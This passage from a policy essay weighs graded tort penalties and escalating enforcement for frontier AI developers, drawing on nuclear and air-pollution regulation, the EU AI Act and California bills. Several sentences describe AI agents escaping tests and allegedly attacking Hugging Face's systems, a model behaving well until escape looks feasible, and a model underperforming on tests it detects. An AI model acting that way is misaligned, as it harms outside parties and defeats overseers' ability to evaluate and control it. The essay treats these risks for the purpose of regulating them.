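| A | 1 in 10 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
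| B | 1 in 1 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $500 million |
| D | 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| E | 1 in 10 | $100 billion | $500 billion |

C's developer would pay $500 million every five years on average, or $100 million a year, which equals the harm it expects to cause. It would then gain from any precaution that reduced the expected harm from catastrophe by more than the precaution cost.

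The scheme fails for the most dangerous projects. Few companies could pay $50 billion, and none could pay $500 billion, so the developers of D and E would again avoid most of the cost. The scheme would work better if near misses were more frequent. If D had one every month, each would cost its developer about $830 million, and the developer would have a strong reason to fix the problem after the first.

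### Objections to Weil's proposal

American courts might find the awards unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. C's award would be 250 times the hospital's $2 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, and nearly all the potential victims of a catastrophe would be outside it. Weil has better support in *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld an award more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, while Weil's proposal is meant to reach developers who took a risk without malice.

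A jury would also have to estimate the risk of an event that has never happened. If C's true risk could be 100 times higher or lower than the best estimate, the right award could be anywhere from $5 million to $50 billion.

A company could respond by preventing the small accidents but not the large ones. It might stop its agents from touching hospital booking systems, for example, without making them any less likely to help with a biological weapon. Weil accepts this possibility in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and proposes giving heavy weight to elasticity, which here means how much the catastrophic risk falls when a developer reduces the smaller harm. If a 10 per cent cut in hospital shutdowns goes with a 10 per cent cut in the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If it goes with a cut of only 1 per cent, the elasticity is 0.1, and a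 court that multiplied the award by the elasticity would charge C's developer $50 million instead of $500 million. The company would then gain less from preventing only the small accidents, but larger awards in other cases would have to make up the difference. Weil also concedes that the scheme would work poorly for catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller ones.

Concealment may be an even greater problem. Bauer-Kahan points out that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reports. A developer that could owe $500 million for an incident would have a strong reason to hide it or settle with the victim privately. The scheme would therefore need compulsory reporting and a penalty for concealment that is large relative to the damages. It also depends on there being a victim, so if an agent escapes from a test and staff catch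 it before it reaches anyone else's computers, nobody can sue, however close it came to causing a disaster.

### Vagueness in the amount

A graded penalty moves much of the vagueness from whether a company is punished to how much it pays. American courts tolerate more vagueness about the size of a penalty. The federal sentencing guidelines used to recommend longer sentences for repeat offenders whose crimes presented a "serious potential risk of physical injury to another", the same words that the Supreme Court had struck down in *Johnson*. In *Beckles v. United States* (2017), the Court let the guidelines stand because they only advised judges on choosing a sentence between the minimum and maximum set by Congress.

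That tolerance has limits. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a car buyer won $4,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages because BMW had concealed that the car had been repainted. The Supreme Court struck down the punitive award, explaining that fairness requires notice of both what conduct is illegal and how severe the penalty might be. The Sanders and Casar bill sets a maximum sentence of 20 years, so two judges who agreed that a manager was guilty could impose sentences more than a decade apart, and the manager could not have predicted which judge would hear the case.

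Legislators can reduce this uncertainty by publishing a formula. For example, they could set the risk limit at 1 in 1,000 and charge $1 million for each additional 1 in 1,000. At a risk of 1 in 999, a developer would owe about $1,000, so neither side would have much reason to fight over exactly where the limit lies. D's developer would owe $9 million and E's $99 million. Experts could still disagree about whether D's risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, which would change the fine by $5 million.

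## Enforcement that escalates in steps

A regulator can act without settling whether D's risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. It can tell the developer to fix a particular fault and use harsher measures only if the developer doesn't.

"Tiered" can refer to several arrangements. The EU AI Act places heavier duties on the developers of more dangerous models. The English sentencing guideline sets larger fines for more dangerous offences. Under escalating enforcement, the regulator's response to a single company becomes harsher over time if a problem is serious or persists.

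### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known account of escalating enforcement is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They draw the regulator's options as a pyramid, wide at the bottom because regulators should use the mildest measures most often. For an AI developer with a badly isolated test network, the steps might be:

1. **Persuasion.** An inspector explains the fault and asks the company to fix it.
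2. **Warning letter.** The regulator sets a deadline and says what will happen if the company misses it.
3. **Civil fine.** The company pays for missing the deadline.
4. **Criminal prosecution.** Prosecutors charge the company, or managers who knowingly ignored the warning.
5. **Licence suspension.** The company must stop testing until an inspector approves the network.
6. **Licence revocation.** The company loses the right to develop frontier models.

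Ayres and Braithwaite think companies have mixed motives. Some want to behave responsibly, and a regulator that punishes them immediately may turn them into opponents who contest every rule. Others will exploit a regulator that only ever persuades. An inspector often can't tell which kind of company they are dealing with, so it makes sense for the regulator to start gently and choose its next step based on how the company responds.

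The gentle steps work only if the company believes that the harsh ones will follow. Suppose fixing the network would cost the company $10 million and a suspension would cost it $500 million. If suspension is the only sanction, and the company sees a 1 in 100 chance that officials would dare to use it over one fault, refusing costs $5 million on average, so the company refuses. If the chance is 1 in 10, refusing costs $50 million on average, and the company fixes the network as soon as the inspector asks.

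Milder sanctions are often more credible. If officials would impose a $20 million fine in four cases out of five, refusing to comply costs a developer $16 million on average, even if nobody believes officials would impose the suspension. The "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders and Casar bill would be hard to use against a company whose models hospitals and the armed forces rely on, so it might deter developers less than a large fine would.

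Like an injunction, a warning letter makes a vague threshold less harmful. C's developer may not know whether C is "unsafe", but it can tell whether it has disconnected the test network by 1 March, and so can a court. But the danger continues while the regulator sends letters.

### How nuclear inspectors grade a fault

The closest working example is the Reactor Oversight Process, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used since 2000. When inspectors find that a plant has done something wrong, NRC staff estimate how much the fault raised the yearly chance of core damage, meaning serious overheating of the reactor's fuel. They then rate the finding green for very low safety significance, white for low to moderate, yellow for substantial or red for high.

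| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | Usual response to one such finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1 million | The company fixes the fault, and normal inspections continue |
| White | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A wider inspection, including whether similar faults exist elsewhere in the plant |
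| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | A broad inspection of how the company runs the plant, and possibly formal orders |

Suppose inspectors learn that an emergency generator could not have started for 73 days because workers had fitted a part wrongly. The chance of core damage at this plant is normally 2 in 100,000 a year, but 5 in 100,000 without the generator. The fault added 3 in 100,000 a year while it lasted. Because 73 days is a fifth of a year, the increase is 6 in 1 million, and the finding is white. If the fault had lasted all year, the finding would have been yellow.

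The NRC sends the company this result as a preliminary finding, which the company can dispute in writing or at a meeting. If the finding stays white, the plant moves from the first to the second of five columns in the Action Matrix, a table that determines how closely the NRC supervises it. Inspectors then check whether the company has understood the cause and repaired the fault. If they are satisfied, the plant can return to normal oversight. Several white findings, or a single yellow or red one, would move the plant to a later column, and a plant in the fifth column is not allowed to operate.

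Most findings never need a detailed calculation. NRC's *Technical Basis for the At-Power Significance Determination Process* (2020) describes how staff first screen out low-risk findings as green. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, for example, the NRC rated a valve problem green but gave a preliminary white to a power-supply fault that had triggered an automatic reactor shutdown. *Confusing Report Card*, by the local watchdog group TMIA, says the colour supposedly depends on how few steps remained before core damage.

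The response can be severe even if nobody is hurt. In 2010, workers at Browns Ferry in Alabama discovered that a valve in an emergency cooling system had failed. The NRC issued a red finding the following year, and the reactor remained under heavier oversight for more than two years.

The colours also apply to performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, a fourth unplanned shutdown in 2016 turned one reactor's indicator from green to white. The NRC now rates reactors every three months. Under its previous system, it rated them about every two years and put poor performers on a Watch List, which required little more than observation. The Dresden plant in Illinois was on the list for nearly eight of that system's last ten years. Without a fixed response to each rating, a regulator can keep warning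 a company for years.

### Why AI faults are harder to grade

Engineers can estimate the chance of reactor core damage because they have decades of failure records for pumps, valves and generators. They map the combinations of failures that could damage the core and add up their probabilities. Core damage is also a well-defined event that usually comes before serious harm to the public. The 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, for instance, released little radiation.

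AI regulators have no such records and no agreed equivalent of core damage. Nobody knows the failure rate of a safeguard against a model that is trying to get around it, and developers replace their models every few months. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, a fault that seemed to add 6 in 1 million might add anything from 6 in 100 million to 6 in 10,000, so the finding could be any of the four colours.

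An AI regulator could instead count the safeguards that remained. If an agent escaped from its test environment but two other safeguards would have stopped it from reaching the internet, the finding might be green. It might be white if one safeguard remained and yellow if none did. If an agent broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the finding would be red. The number of remaining safeguards would be much easier to prove than a probability, but it would mislead regulators if one trick could defeat them all at once.

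Even nuclear inspectors miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC had regarded the plant as a good performer, and its grading system could not respond to damage that nobody had noticed.

### Evidence from air pollution

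The best estimate of what escalation achieves comes from *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), which examines how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the Clean Air Act. The EPA designates repeat offenders as "high priority violators", which exposes them to closer scrutiny and larger fines. The data run from 2007 to 2013 and, according to a summary by Figueiredo, cover 107,705 plants.

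A simple comparison of fines and pollution would be misleading, because the dirtiest plants also receive the most fines. Blundell and colleagues therefore built a model in which each plant decides when to invest in pollution control by weighing the cost against the fines and scrutiny it expects if it waits. The researchers estimated the costs that best explained what plants did, letting costs differ between plants, and then simulated a regulator that did not escalate.

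If that regulator collected the same amount in fines, pollution damage would rise by 164 per cent, for example from $100 million to $264 million. If it instead kept the damage constant, fines would have to rise by 519 per cent, for example from $10 million to about $62 million.

Blundell and colleagues explain the advantage in an appendix with a two-period example in which violations occur by chance and inspectors always find them. In a similar example with invented numbers, a plant develops a fault that would cost $15 million to repair. An inspector visits this year and next.

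| System | Fine this year | Fine next year if the fault remains | What the plant does | Total fines paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $16 million | $16 million | Repairs the fault after the first visit | $16 million |
| Escalating | None | $16 million | Repairs the fault after the first visit | None |

The plant would make the repair under either system, because next year's fine would cost more than the repair. But under the flat system, it also pays for a fault it could not have prevented.

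The advantage shrinks if the plant could have prevented the fault, because it has less reason to be careful if its first violation goes unpunished. This matters more for AI than for air pollution, because a few extra months of smoke do limited damage, whereas an AI developer's first violation might be its worst. An AI regulator should therefore reserve warnings for faults that could not have led to a disaster.

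The EPA never stopped escalating, so the percentages depend on how well the model predicts what plants would have done without escalation. They also come from thousands of plants with frequent violations, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. The study is good evidence that escalation can make limited fines more effective, but we can infer little about AI from the size of the effect.

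An earlier economic model suggests that escalation is especially useful where a law caps fines, as most AI laws do. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), Winston Harrington showed that a regulator can get more compliance from a small maximum fine by inspecting past offenders more often, which gives them an added reason to obey: to escape the extra inspections. A $1 million fine means little to a leading AI company, but months of close inspection that delayed a new model could cost it far more.

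### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has had a similar set of steps for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists them by article of the AI Act.

| Article | Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | To check whether a developer complies |
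| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to it | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
| 93 | Request corrective measures, including restricting or withdrawing the model | Where necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Impose a fine | For an intentional or negligent breach, including a refusal to cooperate with the other steps |

The Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests information, access or corrective measures, much like the persuasion at the bottom of the pyramid. The Commission can also skip steps. For example, if independent scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model without first showing that the developer's documents were inadequate.

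So far, the Commission is known to have used only the lowest formal step. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, its AI Office sent developers a "Simple request for information" on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who advises companies on compliance, thinks the request was less simple than its title suggests. Starting with questions fits the pyramid, but three months is too short to judge whether the Commission would use the higher steps.

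The Commission may not be able to use these powers quickly. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post". The Commission has since opened channels for whistleblower reports and for complaints from the public and from businesses that build on other companies' models.

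Europe's most severe sanction, forcing a developer to withdraw a model, also depends on sales. The developer would lose its European customers but could still use the model inside an American laboratory. That matters because an internal prototype led the attack on Hugging Face. Threatening to withdraw the company's other products might persuade it to be careful, but carrying out the threat would also cut off Europeans who use them.

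### Evaluators and emergency orders in AB 1

California currently has few steps between a company's own report and a fine. A state law creates a voluntary system of approved auditors, but nothing requires AI laboratories to hire one (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In November, state officials recommended independent testing throughout training and use, an emergency shutdown power and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

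AB 1 would supply several of the missing steps. Its state-assigned evaluators would resemble the inspectors the NRC keeps at nuclear plants. An evaluator who noticed a badly isolated network could raise the problem before anything escaped. Evaluators who work alongside a company's engineers for years may become too sympathetic to them. The NRC addresses this risk by limiting how long an inspector can stay at one plant, and California could do the same.

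At the highest step, the bill would let California's Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported. The office could also order a company to disclose information about a critical safety incident. If lives were at imminent risk, the developer would have to report the incident within one hour, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

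Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that the state could shut models down "if the risks are too high", a standard as vague as "unsafe". But a mistaken suspension that officials can lift in a week does much less damage than a mistaken prison sentence. Officials would probably be more willing to suspend one training run or one test than to turn off a model with hundreds of millions of users, so narrow orders would be a more credible threat.

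A federal law could remove these steps. The draft Great American AI Act, which nobody has formally introduced, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. If developers expect Congress to pass it, they have less reason to take California's threats seriously.

### Adjustable speed limits in SB 27

SB 27 would let officials adjust how fast the largest companies can develop AI. It covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The bill would cap research computing power and impose a waiting period for new models starting in April 2027, but Lifland and colleagues point out that legislators have not yet chosen the size of the cap or the length of the wait.

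From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of progress in other ways or require that a minimum amount of computing power be used for safety. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, thinks these powers could extend to absolute limits on how capable models become. The office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. It would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

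This differs from the enforcement pyramid if the same limit applies to every large developer. A company that fixed its test network would face the same limit as one that ignored every warning, so the limit would give it no extra reason to behave well. If the final law allowed it, the office could add that incentive by relaxing the limits for companies that passed inspections and tightening them for companies that failed.

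Officials also need to know whether a company has exceeded its limit. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power, but Lifland and colleagues note that independent verification would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the figures. Developers could also choose how to count their operations, and could do research with models trained on fewer than 10^25 operations, which the bill exempts.

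The timetable is ambitious too. California's new legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January. Moses explains that bills normally take effect the following January unless legislators use an exception, such as an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote.

### When the first violation could be the catastrophe

Escalating enforcement seems to depend on a company committing many small violations before a large one. A factory that emits slightly too much smoke can receive a warning, then a fine, then an order to close, but an AI developer might cause a catastrophe before regulators have issued a first warning.

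Supporters can reply that regulators could take the early steps in response to near misses and reported incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on California's AI law, Ziosi (2026) expects incidents in which models break into outside systems to become more frequent and more serious. OpenAI's 80 losses of control during testing would have given a regulator many chances to act.

How well this works depends on how common near misses are, how many of them the regulator hears about, and how many steps it must go through. The table gives the chance that the regulator learns of enough near misses before the first catastrophe, assuming that near misses and catastrophes both happen at random at steady rates and that the early steps do not reduce the danger.

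| Near misses per catastrophe, on average | Share the regulator hears about | Chance of one known near miss first | Chance of four known near misses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | 91% | 68% |
| 10 | A quarter | 71% | 26% |
| 100 | All | 99% | 96% |
| 100 | A quarter | 96% | 85% |

A regulator that must wait for four incidents before it can suspend a project could easily act too late, especially if companies hide most incidents. It should therefore be able to skip steps when an incident is serious, as the NRC does when it issues a red finding. It may also need to act within hours. OpenAI's agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face for two and a half days, so a quarterly review would have been far too slow.

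The case for escalating enforcement in steps is weaker for dangers that give no warning. Terrorists who use a model to design a biological weapon will try to avoid any visible incident before the attack. A model disposed to escape might behave well until it predicted that an attempt would succeed. For these dangers, regulators have to rely on test results instead of near misses. If a model helps testers complete most stages of a biological attack, the regulator can demand stronger safeguards before anyone tries a real one, much as companies do when a model reaches their own capability thresholds. But a model that detects a test and performs below its ability could defeat this approach as well.

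Companies would have a reason to hide near misses, as they would under Weil's proposal to charge for them, because each report could bring a suspension closer. To encourage reporting, US aviation regulators generally spare pilots a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime. An AI regulator could similarly waive the fine for a near miss that a developer reported within a day, and punish concealment severely. It would still order the developer to fix the fault, and a developer that kept reporting the same fault would move up the pyramid.
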